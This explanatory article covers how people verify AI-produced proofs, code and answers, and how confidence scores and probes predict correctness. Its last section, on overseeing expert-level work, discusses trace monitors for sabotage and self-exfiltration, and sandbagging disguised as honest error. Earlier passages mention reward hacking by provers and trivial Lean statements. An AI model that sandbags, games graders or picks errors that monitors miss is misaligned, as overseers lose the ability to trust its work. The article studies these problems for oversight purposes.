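For the hardest competitions, one model both wrote and graded the proofs. It first wrote 64 proofs of each problem and 64 critiques of each proof, then repeatedly revised the best proofs using the critiques. It stopped when a proof passed all 64 checks or after 16 rounds. Mathematicians then marked the proof it had scored highest.

| Competition | Problems fully solved | Share of points |
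|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 (for undergraduates) | 11 of 12 | 98.3% |

The first two results are at gold-medal level, and the Putnam score of 118 out of 120 beat the best human score of 90. Shao and colleagues report that the 20 fully solved problems passed all 64 checks. On the others, they report that the model "typically" identified the real faults in its own proofs, which a model that only praised its own work could not have done.

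However, the experts marked only the proof that the model rated highest for each problem, so we can't tell from these results how often the grader rejects sound proofs or passes flawed ones in general. Only four problems were not fully solved, and "typically" leaves room for an exception among them. Even if no faulty proof had passed alongside the 20 good ones, more than a tenth of the proofs the grader passes overall could plausibly be faulty.

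Some of the paper's other comparisons depend on the grader being right. DeepSeek's prover beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 in-house problems, but DeepSeek's own grader scored the proofs. The same grader had set the prover's training reward, so the prover may have learned to write proofs that this grader scores highly, whether or not they are correct. The results marked by experts don't have this problem.

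*Hard2Verify* gives a fuller comparison with people because it includes both correct and incorrect solutions. GPT-5's high score on it suggests that the best models can now grade olympiad proofs well, though not perfectly.

Research mathematics often has no human grades to compare with. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central conjecture about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to optimisation problems. The next day, Aaronson (2026) noted in *The Mathocalypse* that humans had so far understood hardly any of the proofs. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked for years towards proving the conjecture, but found the paper with the proof impossible to read without AI help. When she asked OpenAI's Astra model to state two of the key claims, it had to assemble them from passages all over the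 paper.

Quanta Magazine reports a similar reaction to a nearly 100-page paper, written with Claude, which shows that the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure (roughly, that complex numbers can serve as coordinates on it). The geometer Mohammed Abouzaid called the paper very poorly written. People take a long time to grade work like this, and their grade may depend on an AI model's explanation of the proof.

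### Answers that anyone can check

Sometimes nobody needs to read the reasoning, because a verifier can check the answer directly. RSA encryption relies on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its two prime factors, and researchers test that difficulty on published challenge numbers. On 19 September 2026, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored one of them, the 270-digit RSA-896. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the number and its two 135-digit factors, which anyone can multiply to check the result.

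Finding the factors took ten days and about 30 GPU-years of computing, according to Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*. Checking them takes a single multiplication. Part of it is possible on paper. The factors end in 557,919 and 513,489, and

557,919 × 513,489 = 286,485,269,391

RSA-896 ends in 269,391, as it should. This catches most random mistakes, and multiplying the full numbers catches them all.

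Claude adapted existing factoring software to run on graphics processors. A mistake in that code could have wasted the ten days but could not have made a wrong pair of factors multiply to the right number. Multiplying the factors would be just as good a check if Claude's trace were full of errors, or if there were no trace.

It is also a narrow check. Multiplication does not show that the two factors are prime, though a separate quick test can. It also does not show how long the search took, how much of the work Claude did, or whether the method would succeed on longer keys. Ivezic (2026) argues in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that ordinary computers still cannot feasibly factor the 2048-bit keys in common use.

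Some results in pure mathematics are nearly as easy to check. The Jacobian conjecture of 1939 held that if a polynomial map's Jacobian determinant (the factor by which it scales volume near each point) is the same non-zero number everywhere, then another polynomial map can reverse it. The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem* reports that Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Fable 5 refuted it with one map from three-dimensional space to itself. A reader can calculate the determinant directly, and can confirm that no map reverses this one by checking that it sends two different points to the same place.

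### A counterexample that needs a proof

A counterexample is not always a certificate. The invariant subspace problem concerns Hilbert spaces, which have lengths and angles like ordinary space but may have infinitely many dimensions. A bounded operator is a linear rule that moves the points of the space and stretches nothing by more than a fixed factor. The question was whether every such operator on a standard infinite-dimensional Hilbert space (a separable complex one) maps some closed subspace, other than the zero point and the whole space, into itself.

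In December 2026, Anthropic released a paper and a formal proof in Lean, both credited to Claude, which show that the answer is no. The counterexample is an explicit operator, but confirming it requires a proof, because no single calculation can rule out all of the infinitely many subspaces.

Lean's kernel is a program that accepts a proof only if each step follows by fixed rules from the axioms and earlier results. How the author found the steps and how convincing they sound make no difference. A reader still has to trust the kernel, the axioms and the formal statement of the theorem. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) examined all three.

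The auditors rebuilt the proof from its source files, without running any of Anthropic's scripts, and passed it through three separately written checkers, so a bug in one would matter only if the others had it too. The auditors also traced all 55,855 items that the main theorems depend on and found three standard axioms and no unproved gaps. When they gave one checker a version missing a necessary axiom, it rejected that version, which showed that it did not accept everything it received.

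The formal proof also resolves a contradiction in the literature. Two papers from 2023 argued that every such operator has an invariant subspace. If the new theorem is correct, both papers are wrong, and readers can know this without finding the mistake in either one.

Formal checking now works at a very large scale. In Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, including about 29,500 intermediate theorems. Andrew Wiles's original proof was 129 pages long and took months to verify. Nobody could check 13 million lines by reading them, but a trusted checker makes that unnecessary, so a reader can concentrate on the statement being proved, which is only that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2.

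### Does the formal statement say what was meant?

A proof checker doesn't test whether a formal statement matches the question people had in mind. The two could easily have differed for the invariant subspace problem. Mathematicians have known since the 1980s that some operators on Banach spaces, a broader class of spaces that may lack angles, have no invariant subspace. If the Lean statement had specified only a Banach space, a correct proof of it would have passed all three checkers without establishing anything new.

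The auditors therefore expanded every definition in the statement until only terms from Lean's standard mathematical library were left, and confirmed that the statement concerns Hilbert spaces, bounded operators and closed subspaces. When they removed the word "closed", the proof no longer passed. This is reassuring because the altered statement is false. Starting from any non-zero point, one can apply the operator repeatedly and take all finite combinations of the results. These form a subspace that the operator maps into itself, and it is always too small to fill the space. The auditors also proved this formally.

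Checking the formal statement still takes reading and judgment, as monitoring a reasoning trace does, but there is far less to read. The difficulty depends on the theorem. Fermat's equation is easy to compare with its formal version, but if a result relies on many technical definitions, a specialist might be the only one to notice a small difference.

Even in honest work, a formal proof can differ from the paper it formalizes. Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), a blog post about four papers on lattices (the mathematics behind some newer encryption), points to Anthropic's list of places where the Lean version departs from the papers. It adds that a formal proof that a method is faster in theory does not show that anyone can break encryption in practice. Similarly, Anthropic notes that the Fermat project proves several famous theorems, such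 as Ribet's, only in the special cases that the argument needs. The proof of Fermat's theorem is complete, but it would be a mistake to cite the project as a proof of Ribet's theorem in general.

A model under pressure to pass may exploit the difference. The small model in the Lean translation experiment, for example, could do so by writing trivial statements that compiled. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* describes the same weakness in a system that converts a user's request into structured data and then checks every later step. If the conversion is wrong, the later checks can't reveal the error, because they all rely on the converted version being correct. As a partial remedy, the paper requires each piece of text in the data to be copied exactly from the request. This prevents the system from inventing text, but the system can still misunderstand what the text asks for.

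### Code that passes its tests

Tests have the same limit as formal statements, and they also cover only some of the possible inputs. Suppose a model writes a function that treats every year divisible by 4 as a leap year. The function passes tests on 2000, 2023 and 2024. An experienced programmer would reject it at once, because 2100 is divisible by 4 but will not be a leap year.

A formal proof would cover every year, but it would show only that the program meets the specification it was given. If the specification requires only that a sorting program return a list in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. An expert reviewer may reject code for reasons that neither the tests nor the specification cover, such as storing passwords in plain text.

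*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* distinguishes exhaustive checks, which guarantee the property they specify, from checks that can catch certain bad outputs but can't prove that the remaining ones are right. For example, one component adds explanations of terms to a text. An exhaustive check ensures that it deletes nothing and inserts only entries from a fixed dictionary. No check establishes that it has explained the right terms in the right places, which is left to the judgment of a small language model.

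Anwar et al. and Wen et al. used better tests in their coding experiments to identify faulty programs that had passed weaker ones. Expert review is a harder standard, so passing even the hidden tests would not show that a reviewer should accept the code.

### An algorithm that its authors checked by hand

Verifiers learn least from running code when a claim covers infinitely many cases. A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network, such as cables joining a group of towns. In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted an algorithm that finds one without making random choices and in linear time, which means its running time grows in proportion to the size of the network. The problem had been open for decades. Aaronson reports that they credited the main ideas entirely to an AI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, and described their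 own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying those ideas.

Anyone who runs the algorithm on a network can check the resulting tree quickly, since existing methods verify a spanning tree in linear time. But checking trees, however many, can't show that the algorithm works on every network. Timing it can't establish the main claim, that it runs in linear time, either. An algorithm that Bernard Chazelle published in 2000 misses linear time only by a factor that stays below five for any network a computer could store. Timing can't distinguish that from true linear time, so the result depends on a proof.

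The authors' check is therefore more like a critique than a multiplication, because it relies on what three specialists know and how carefully they worked. They did have an advantage over someone who only reads a trace and gives a verdict, because it is hard to simplify an argument without finding out what each part is for. Someone rewriting an argument is likely to notice a step that is unnecessary or doesn't follow. Other readers can then check the clearer version themselves. Moshkovitz could not do this with the Unique Games paper, even though its proof has a Lean certificate.

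Other recent work on algorithms uses both approaches. For *Constant-Round Massively Parallel Algorithms for Approximate MSTs in Metric Spaces* (2026), the researchers developed the ideas behind two theorems in discussions with ChatGPT-6 Astra and state that they verified everything themselves, including the references. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), which also had help from AI models, comes with Lean files for its shortest-path results. A reader can rely on Lean to check the proof, but still has to confirm that the formal definition of running time matches what the title suggests.

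## Can the trace tell us how likely the answer is to be right?

When nobody can check an answer by running it, multiplying it out or proving it formally, a reader may settle for estimating how likely it is to be right. The reader could base the estimate on the model's stated confidence, the length of its trace, how often repeated attempts agree, or a probe on its activations. None of these checks the argument, but several work much better than guessing. On some sets of questions, the best ones rank a right answer above a wrong one about nine times in ten. Much of that success probably comes from recognising hard questions, though, and it is harder to tell right from wrong attempts at the same question.

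### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score is well calibrated if answers given at 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. It discriminates well if right answers get higher scores than wrong ones. A score can have either property without the other.

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into groups with similar confidence, find the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and average the gaps, with more weight for larger groups:

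ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc_b − conf_b|

Here N is the number of answers, n_b is the number in group b, acc_b is the share of them that are right, and conf_b is their average confidence.

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the same quantity as a monitor's AUC. Here it is the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting as half. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the confidence c and the result z, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

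Brier = (1/N) × Σ (c − z)²

A lower Brier score is better, and *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that the score reflects both calibration and discrimination.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence, of which 70 are right, and 100 at 60% confidence, of which 50 are right. Confidence exceeds accuracy by 20 points in the first group and 10 in the second. The groups are the same size, so the ECE is the average of the two gaps, 0.15. The 120 right answers and 80 wrong ones make 9,600 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 70 × 50 = 3,500 pairs, and the two tie in 70 × 30 + 50 × 50 = 4,600. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (3,500 + 2,300)/9,600, or about 0.60.

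| Confidence stated for the two groups | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60% | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.255 |
| 60% for all 200 answers | 0 | 0.50 | 0.240 |
| 70% and 50% | 0 | 0.60 | 0.230 |

If the model states 60% every time, it gets a perfect ECE and a slightly better Brier score, but its confidence no longer helps anyone decide which answers to check. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses constant confidence to make the same point. In practice, some methods of estimating confidence also get an ECE close to zero by giving answers similar scores, so *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026), which compares such methods, doesn't highlight the best ECE in its results.

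The last row of the table is the best of the three. It keeps the two groups apart and corrects the numbers, but finding the right corrections requires checking some answers.

### Hard questions and wrong attempts

A score can have a high AUROC overall and still fail to separate right from wrong attempts at the same question. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) gives an example with two questions and ten attempts at each. Nine attempts at the easy question are right, and all ten get a score of 1. Only one attempt at the hard question is right, and all ten get a score of 0. Over all 20 attempts, the AUROC is 0.9. Within each question it is 0.5, because every attempt has the same score.

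The score in this example would still help someone decide whether to trust an answer. But it contains no information about the reasoning, and a reader could have produced it from the questions alone. Yeadon and colleagues worried that monitors that predict correctness might use the same shortcut.

*Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) defines a measure of how often a right attempt has higher confidence than a wrong attempt at the same question. Because both attempts are at the same question, a model can't score well just by being more confident on easier questions. This comparison matters for the paper's method, which uses confidence to weight the votes when several attempts disagree. If every attempt at a question had the same confidence, the weights would change nothing.

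### Stated confidence and repeated attempts

The simplest method is to ask the model how sure it is. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) tested this with three open reasoning models on 17 sets of questions. Each model rated its confidence from 0 to 100 along with its answer. The researchers also had the models attempt each question several times and measured the share of attempts that gave the most common answer.

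Finally, they averaged the two signals:

score = ½ × (share of attempts giving the most common answer) + ½ × (average confidence stated in those attempts)

If six of eight attempts give 18, with an average confidence of 80%, the score is (0.75 + 0.80)/2 = 0.775. The score is good for ranking answers, but it isn't necessarily the chance that 18 is right.

| AUROC | Stated confidence, 1 attempt | Agreement, 2 attempts | Agreement, 8 attempts | Both signals, 2 attempts | Both signals, 8 attempts |
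|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.713 | 0.706 | 0.794 | 0.842 | 0.884 |
| Other technical subjects | 0.738 | 0.666 | 0.755 | 0.802 | 0.820 |
| Humanities, law and business | 0.685 | 0.633 | 0.713 | 0.749 | 0.770 |

Combining the two signals over two attempts worked better than using either one alone over eight. This makes sense if the signals fail on different questions. An answer may have high confidence but change on another attempt, or may have low confidence but come up repeatedly.

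Del and colleagues note that studies from 2025 found that reasoning models' stated confidence was informative, but those studies looked at only one attempt per question. The new results vary a lot by subject. With one attempt, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.792 for engineering and 0.574 for law, where it was not much better than guessing. Using eight attempts and both signals raised the figure for law only to 0.681.

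Newer and larger models can do better. In one comparison in *Confidence Comes from Experience*, Claude Sonnet 4.6's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.895 and an ECE of 0.036. Agreement across ten attempts ranked Claude's answers slightly less well (AUROC 0.865) and was much less well calibrated (ECE 0.132). Gemini 3.5 Flash's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.882 and an ECE of 0.138.

Del and colleagues scored only the most common answer to each question. Their figures therefore measure how well the signals separate questions a model gets right from questions it gets wrong, and much of the result could come from the signals reflecting how hard each question is.

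We can also use agreement to choose between attempts, by taking the most common answer. This works only when the most common answer is right. A model that has learned a false dose limit for a drug will probably use it in every attempt, and the attempts will then agree on the wrong dose. Two different models can also share an error, but attempts by the same model are even more likely to.

### What a reader can see in the text

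Hedging and backtracking are the most obvious signs of doubt, but they are ambiguous. A model that writes "wait, that can't be right" may be confused or about to fix a mistake. In the geometry trace that Du and colleagues analysed, only one of the model's two expressions of doubt led to a correction. Some checking is also routine, like Qwen3-32B's 13 checks of the answer 16. To interpret such signs, a reader would need to know how often that model is right when it writes this way.

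Length is easier to measure. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) studied Ouro-RLTT, a small open model that, unusually, runs the same layers four times for each token. On 170 school maths problems, simple measures of length predicted whether the answer was right with an AUROC of 0.687, and longer solutions were more often wrong.

Part of this result is probably an artefact of the 224-token limit on each solution, because an answer that ran out of space counted as wrong. When Kirin repeated the test on other problems with that limit, about 61% of answers counted as right. With twice the space, 94% of the answers that could be read were right. So length may have indicated which solutions had been cut short.

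Among attempts at the same question, longer ones can even be more likely to be right. Kirin also gave the model logic puzzles, which list some facts and rules and ask whether a statement is true, false or unknown. In 78% of the pairs with one right and one wrong attempt at the same puzzle, the right attempt stated its answer later. This is consistent with the usual pattern, because hard questions lead to long solutions and more mistakes, while on a given question a rushed answer may be more likely to be wrong. On school maths problems, the timing of the answer made almost no difference.

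### Token probabilities

A model assigns a probability to every token it writes, so anyone with access to these probabilities can measure its confidence without asking it. But a reasoning model has usually settled on an answer in its trace before it states that answer. If the model concludes in its trace that the flower bed needs 20 metres of fence, "20" is a very likely next token even if the correct length is 18. The probability of the answer then mostly shows whether the answer follows from the trace.

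*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images, and its results fit this explanation. Without reasoning, a measure based on token probabilities was the best calibrated of three measures in 13 of 16 combinations of model and test. With reasoning, its calibration usually got worse. For one model on a set of visual maths problems, the measure's ECE rose from 0.047 to 0.200. With reasoning, agreement across attempts became better calibrated in all 16 combinations and was the best of the three measures in 13.

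The probabilities of the tokens in the trace are not much help either, at least early on. In Kirin's logic puzzles, the probabilities of the first 48 tokens predicted whether the answer was right with an AUROC of 0.515, where 0.5 is chance.

### Probes on hidden states

A probe might find signs of error that don't appear in the trace. To build one, researchers run the model on questions with known answers, record its activations, and train a small classifier on these activations to tell right attempts from wrong ones.

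Kirin trained a probe on the first 48 tokens of reasoning to predict whether the answer would be right, leaving out attempts that had already stated an answer so that the probe couldn't simply check it. On the first set of logic puzzles, the probe's AUROC was 0.758, but two facts about each puzzle, the number of rules needed to solve it and the length of the prompt, gave 0.686 alone. On a second, harder set, token probabilities and six facts about the puzzle did as well as the probe (0.681 and 0.683). Combining them all gave 0.734, a gain small enough to be due to chance.

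The probe was therefore at least partly detecting puzzle difficulty. Kirin then compared right and wrong attempts at the same puzzle, which the probe can't tell apart by difficulty.

| What scored the first 48 tokens | Right attempt scored higher |
|---|---|
| Token probabilities and facts about the puzzle | 52% |
| Probe on hidden states | 74% |
| Word-frequency classifier | 75% |
| Language model trained to read the text | 72% |

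Both the probe and classifiers that used only the text could distinguish right attempts from wrong ones. The table is based on 73 pairs, so the small differences between the last three rows are not meaningful. It is also unclear how much any of these methods relied on the logic of the attempts. The probe chose correctly in 76% of the pairs where the wrong attempt answered first, but in only 52% of the others, so it may mainly have detected that the model was about to answer too quickly.

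The result did not carry over to other settings. On school maths problems, the probe scored the right attempt higher in 53% of pairs, and on a closely related model it did so in 57%. Neither figure is clearly different from 50%. The probe also did not measurably improve decisions about when not to answer once Kirin had several finished attempts and a measure of how far they agreed.

Other researchers have also found that much of what probes detect can be found in the visible text or the model's output confidence. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports that when models write their own answers, ten simple features of the visible text predict correctness at least as well as probes do. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability in Transformers*, tested 13 models and found that adjusting mainly for the model's output confidence removed an average of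 57.7% of the probe's signal. His probes predicted how badly a model would do on each next token of a text, not whether its reasoning was correct.

Carmichael also used these probes to flag wrong answers to factual and medical questions. When the probes flagged 20% of answers, the errors that they caught and confidence missed usually made up 11% to 13% of all errors. Random flags could do about as well. If confidence catches 40% of the errors, flagging a random 20% of answers will catch a fifth of the remaining 60%, which is 12% of all errors.

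A probe has an advantage when the model has computed something that its output doesn't show. In one test in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, a model received a list of an ant's moves on a grid and a claim about where the ant ended up. On short paths, a probe scored 0.70 at telling true claims from false ones, compared with 0.59 for a score based on the model's output (chance is 0.5). On paths too long for the model to track without writing, the probe scored only 0.58, since it could detect little in the activations that the model had not computed.

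Some reports of success are hard to interpret because they omit a baseline. *What Am I Missing?* (2026) trained probes to predict whether Qwen models would get a question right. The probes' Brier scores ranged from 0.157 for the smallest model to 0.121 for the largest. For a model that is right 86% of the time, predicting 86% for every answer would give a score of 0.12.

### Which signals can judge an attempt?

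Facts about the question can't show which of two attempts at it is more likely to be right. Confidence that the model states before it starts to reason can't either, except by luck. *CALIBER* (2026), which trains models to state their confidence both before and after reasoning, points out that the first statement can draw only on the question, while the second can also draw on the trace and the answer.

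Confidence in a finished attempt helps at least somewhat to tell right from wrong attempts at the same question. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* found that the wider the gap in confidence between two answers to the same question, the more often the more confident answer was right. Agreement between attempts can identify the right answer if most attempts are right. Kirin's probe and text classifiers could also tell right from wrong attempts on one type of puzzle. But the high AUROCs that researchers report for stated confidence and agreement don't measure how well either separates right from wrong attempts at the same question.

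### Why a track record can replace understanding

A reader has to understand an argument to check it, but can use a calibrated score knowing only how often answers with that score were right in the past. For example, a person who knows no chemistry can learn from 100 checked answers that a model is right about 70% of the time when its stated confidence is 90%, and can then treat "90%" as 70%. The score might come from the model's words, its activations or the length of its trace. The reader doesn't need to know why the score predicts correctness, as long as it continues to do so.

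*Confidence Comes from Experience* applies this idea in two methods that estimate confidence from a record of past attempts. In the comparison where Gemini 3.5 Flash's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.138, the two methods had ECEs of 0.021 and 0.032. Their AUROCs, 0.904 and 0.913, were only slightly higher than stated confidence's. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose stated confidence was much worse, they improved the AUROC as well, from 0.774 to 0.878 and 0.893.

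Even a good track record applies only to groups of answers, so it can't show which 30 of 100 answers are wrong, or where the mistake is in any of them. Measuring precisely how often the answers are right also takes a lot of checking. If 70 of 100 checked answers are right, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 61% to 79%.

### When the questions change

A record is a guide only to new questions that resemble the old ones. Suppose that a model's 90%-confidence answers are right 80% of the time on familiar topics and 40% of the time on unfamiliar ones. If three quarters of the checked answers were on familiar topics, the recorded accuracy will be 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 40% = 70%. Someone who relies on that figure for work entirely on unfamiliar topics will expect 70% of the answers to be right, but only 40% will be. They couldn't detect the drop from the confidence scores, which are 90%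 on both kinds of topic.

A model's stated confidence can also separate right answers from wrong ones well on some tasks and barely at all on others. *Confidence Comes from Experience* reports an AUROC of 0.882 for Gemini 3.5 Flash's stated confidence in one comparison, but 0.587 in another with different tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell less, from 0.895 to 0.789. Gemini's better result alone would have given little reason to expect the worse one.

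The problem is most serious where nobody can check any answers. A probe has to be trained on labelled attempts. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), for example, labels attempts by their final answers or by rollouts, and both kinds of label require a known answer. Stated confidence and agreement don't require one, but without checked answers nobody can know how often answers that score 90% are right. People can measure this on easier questions and assume that the results also apply to harder ones, but they have no way to test that assumption.

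### When training rewards sounding sure

Developers can train a model to state its confidence accurately, but whether this works depends on the exact form of the reward. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of being right. The reward could be 1 minus the gap between its stated confidence and the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong), or 1 minus the square of that gap, which is based on the Brier score.

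| Confidence stated | Average reward, plain gap | Average reward, squared gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 70% | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| 100% | 0.70 | 0.70 |

If a model has a 70% chance of being right and is penalized by the plain gap between its stated probability and the outcome, it gets the highest average reward by claiming to be certain. If the penalty is the squared gap, it does best by stating 70%, and in general by stating its real chance of being right. DeepSeek used a plain gap to reward its prover's self-assessments. That may be fine for choosing a grade, but it wouldn't teach a model to give probabilities.

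The squared gap also rewards a model very little for telling its right answers from its wrong ones. In the example with 200 answers, a model that states 70% and 50% for the two groups would earn 0.77 on average, while a model that states 60% for everything would earn 0.76. Training could therefore produce good calibration without much discrimination, so it is important that *CALIBER* and *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) report both ECE and AUROC for their training methods.

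If training rewards a model for people's approval and people prefer confident answers, the model may learn to sound sure whether or not it is right. Any record from before that training of how often its confident answers were right would then be out of date. If the model ended up stating 90% for every answer, its stated confidence would not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and adjusting the numbers could not fix that.

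Tests can create a similar incentive. Artificial Analysis (2025), an independent testing firm, argues that when a test rewards right answers and doesn't penalize wrong ones, models and the companies that train them have a reason to attempt every question. A guess on such a test can raise the score but can't lower it.

### Guessing instead of abstaining

The firm's own test of factual knowledge, AA-Omniscience, penalises wrong answers but not refusals. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines its "hallucination rate" as

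wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

This rate is the number of questions a model answered wrongly, divided by the number it answered wrongly, partially or not at all. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, the lowest of any model.

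The first figure, 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, leaves out every question that the model got right, so the share of its answers that are wrong is much lower. If a model with this rate got 70% of the questions right, it would give wrong answers to 0.59 × 30%, or about 18%, of all the questions.

The firm published enough scores to calculate approximate shares for three of the models. The figures for Claude Opus 5.5 come from its hallucination rate and its net score of 48, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

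| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Right, as a share of right and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 96% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 79% |

Argon's definite answers are more reliable than Opus's, but Argon gives them much less often. Opus answers more questions correctly, whether through knowledge or guessing.

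A low rate doesn't prove that a model is good at recognising which questions it can't answer correctly, since a model that refused every question would have a rate of zero. Argon clearly does better than that, because it answers about half the questions and is nearly always right when it does. But some of the difference between the models may come from how confident each must be before it answers, which developers can change through training. A model that guesses often might still be able to identify which of its answers are guesses, although this test doesn't measure that.

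The rate also depends on the questions. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), published on 30 September, put Argon's rate at 15%. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy or were public, added new ones and corrected others. On the revised set, Argon's rate was 4%, while GPT-6 Astra's went from 51% to 50%.

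## What does this mean for overseeing expert-level work?

A confidence score is only useful if people have checked enough similar answers, and for expert-level work they often haven't. Overseers then have to rely partly on monitors, and researchers differ on what these should look for. Korbak and colleagues propose reading traces for "the intent to misbehave", which mainly requires working out what the model decided. AISI's technical primer also calls for monitoring to detect mistakes, which requires judging whether the decision is correct.

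### Looking for intent or looking for mistakes

The case for looking for intent is that the harms Korbak and colleagues worry about most, such as a model sabotaging research or copying itself out of its developer's control, probably require planning, and a model has to work through long plans in its trace. Training on final answers also doesn't directly reward or punish what the trace contains, so a model may write things there that it wouldn't tell the user. A monitor can often recognise a harmful plan without being as skilled as the model that made it.

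Such a monitor can be useful even if it raises many false alarms. Korbak and colleagues point out that a developer can respond to a suspicious action by having the model try again, which may take few resources. Trying again helps less with mistakes, because a model that lacks a fact will probably get it wrong again.

Korbak and colleagues don't claim that this is enough. They leave open whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning, and expect some dangerous actions to take little thought once people trust models with more high-stakes tasks. If a model can take such an action without writing out its reasoning, a harmless-looking trace is weak evidence that the model is safe.

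The reason to look for mistakes is that a wrong action can do harm whatever the model intended. An agent that sets a drug dose too high can hurt the patient even if it was trying to help. AISI's primer gives critical national infrastructure, AI safety research and financial services as examples of high-stakes settings for AI agents. Honest mistakes are also probably much more common than sabotage, at least for now.

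AISI's own definitions differ slightly in this respect. The primer defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. The technical report by Taylor and colleagues, which AISI published the same day, defines it as the extent to which someone can catch an agent doing something undesirable. The second definition could cover mistakes, since they are undesirable, but a developer could easily test only for misconduct and report the result as "monitorability".

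The two aims are compatible, and an overseer will usually want both, but success at one is not good evidence of success at the other. If a monitor catches 95% of attempts to cheat on programming tests, that is a good reason to use it against cheating, but almost no evidence that it would notice a wrong drug dose.

### When an error could be either

Some deliberate errors look exactly like honest mistakes. The AI Security Institute warns that this can happen with sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it could. For example, if a model analysing a drug trial leaves 12 patients out of its count of side effects, the omission could look the same whether it was deliberate or accidental.

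| What happened | Found by reading for intent | Found by checking the work |
|---|---|---|
| The model overlooked the patients | Nothing | The count is too low |
| It left them out on purpose, and its trace contains the plan | The plan | The count is too low |
| It left them out on purpose, and its trace doesn't contain the plan | Nothing | The count is too low |
| It counted correctly, but planned in its trace to copy the patients' records without permission | The plan | Nothing |

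A reader can't tell from this one analysis whether the error was an oversight or part of a plan the model didn't write down. Checking the work catches the error in both cases, so the distinction may not matter for preventing harm. It matters afterwards, because a developer would respond very differently to a careless model than to a dishonest one.

A series of errors gives more evidence than a single error. If honest miscounts were equally likely to be too high or too low, the chance of ten in a row being too low would be 1 in 1,024. But honest errors can also be consistently too high or too low. For example, a program that skips records with a missing date would make every count too low.

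Yeadon and colleagues studied honest physics errors partly because models seldom misbehave on demand and planted misbehaviour may not resemble real misbehaviour. But their results probably overstate how well monitors would catch sabotage, because a model trying to avoid detection, unlike an honest one, could choose mistakes that monitors tend to miss.

### How AI does on real research work

In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that studies progress in AI, tested six models on 11 tasks from its own work. The tasks ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Epoch would have rejected each piece of work or sent it back for revision. It had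 already dropped one basic charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try.

One of GPT-6 Astra's mistakes shows why expert-level work is hard to oversee. It ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A reader could easily see this conclusion and confirm the 22% by counting, but had to realise that the limit had caused the failures to reject the conclusion.

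In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports a further round, from November, in which again none of six models met the standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. When Epoch graded the work by hand, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

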